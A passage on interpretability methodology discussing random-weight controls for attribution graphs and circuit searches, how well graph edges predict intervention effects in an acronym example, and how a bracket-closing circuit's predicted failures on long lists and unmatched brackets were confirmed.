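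An untrained control shows what the architecture and the method produce without learning, as the untrained OLMo did for communities of stream coordinates. For the acronym graph, the control would be a graph of the same prompt, made with a transcoder trained on the model at its random starting weights. Kenney's motif counts had no such control. For the bracket circuit, the control would be the same search run on a sparse model with random weights. Drori cites studies in which similar searches found parts of random networks that performed well on vision tasks, so finding a circuit is not enough to show that training produced it. The trained model's circuit should at least be much smaller than the random model's.

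Finally, the statistic should predict the effect of an intervention that was not used to build the graph. This is the most direct evidence that it describes how the model works. In the acronym graph, suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA", as the edges implied. Across many pairs of features, the influence of one on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first. However, predictions were much worse many layers downstream. Ameisen and colleagues also kept the attention patterns fixed and usually chose the layers where an intervention had the largest effect, so a stricter test would choose those layers in advance. These experiments support the edges, but a motif count would have to predict something that the edge weights alone do not.

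The bracket circuit did better. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail on very long lists because it relies on an average. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average drops to 0.1 and the model closes only one. They also expected unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list to raise the average and make the model close two brackets. Both errors occurred in the full model, and long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues made these predictions by following a few edges and working out what each node does, without graph statistics.
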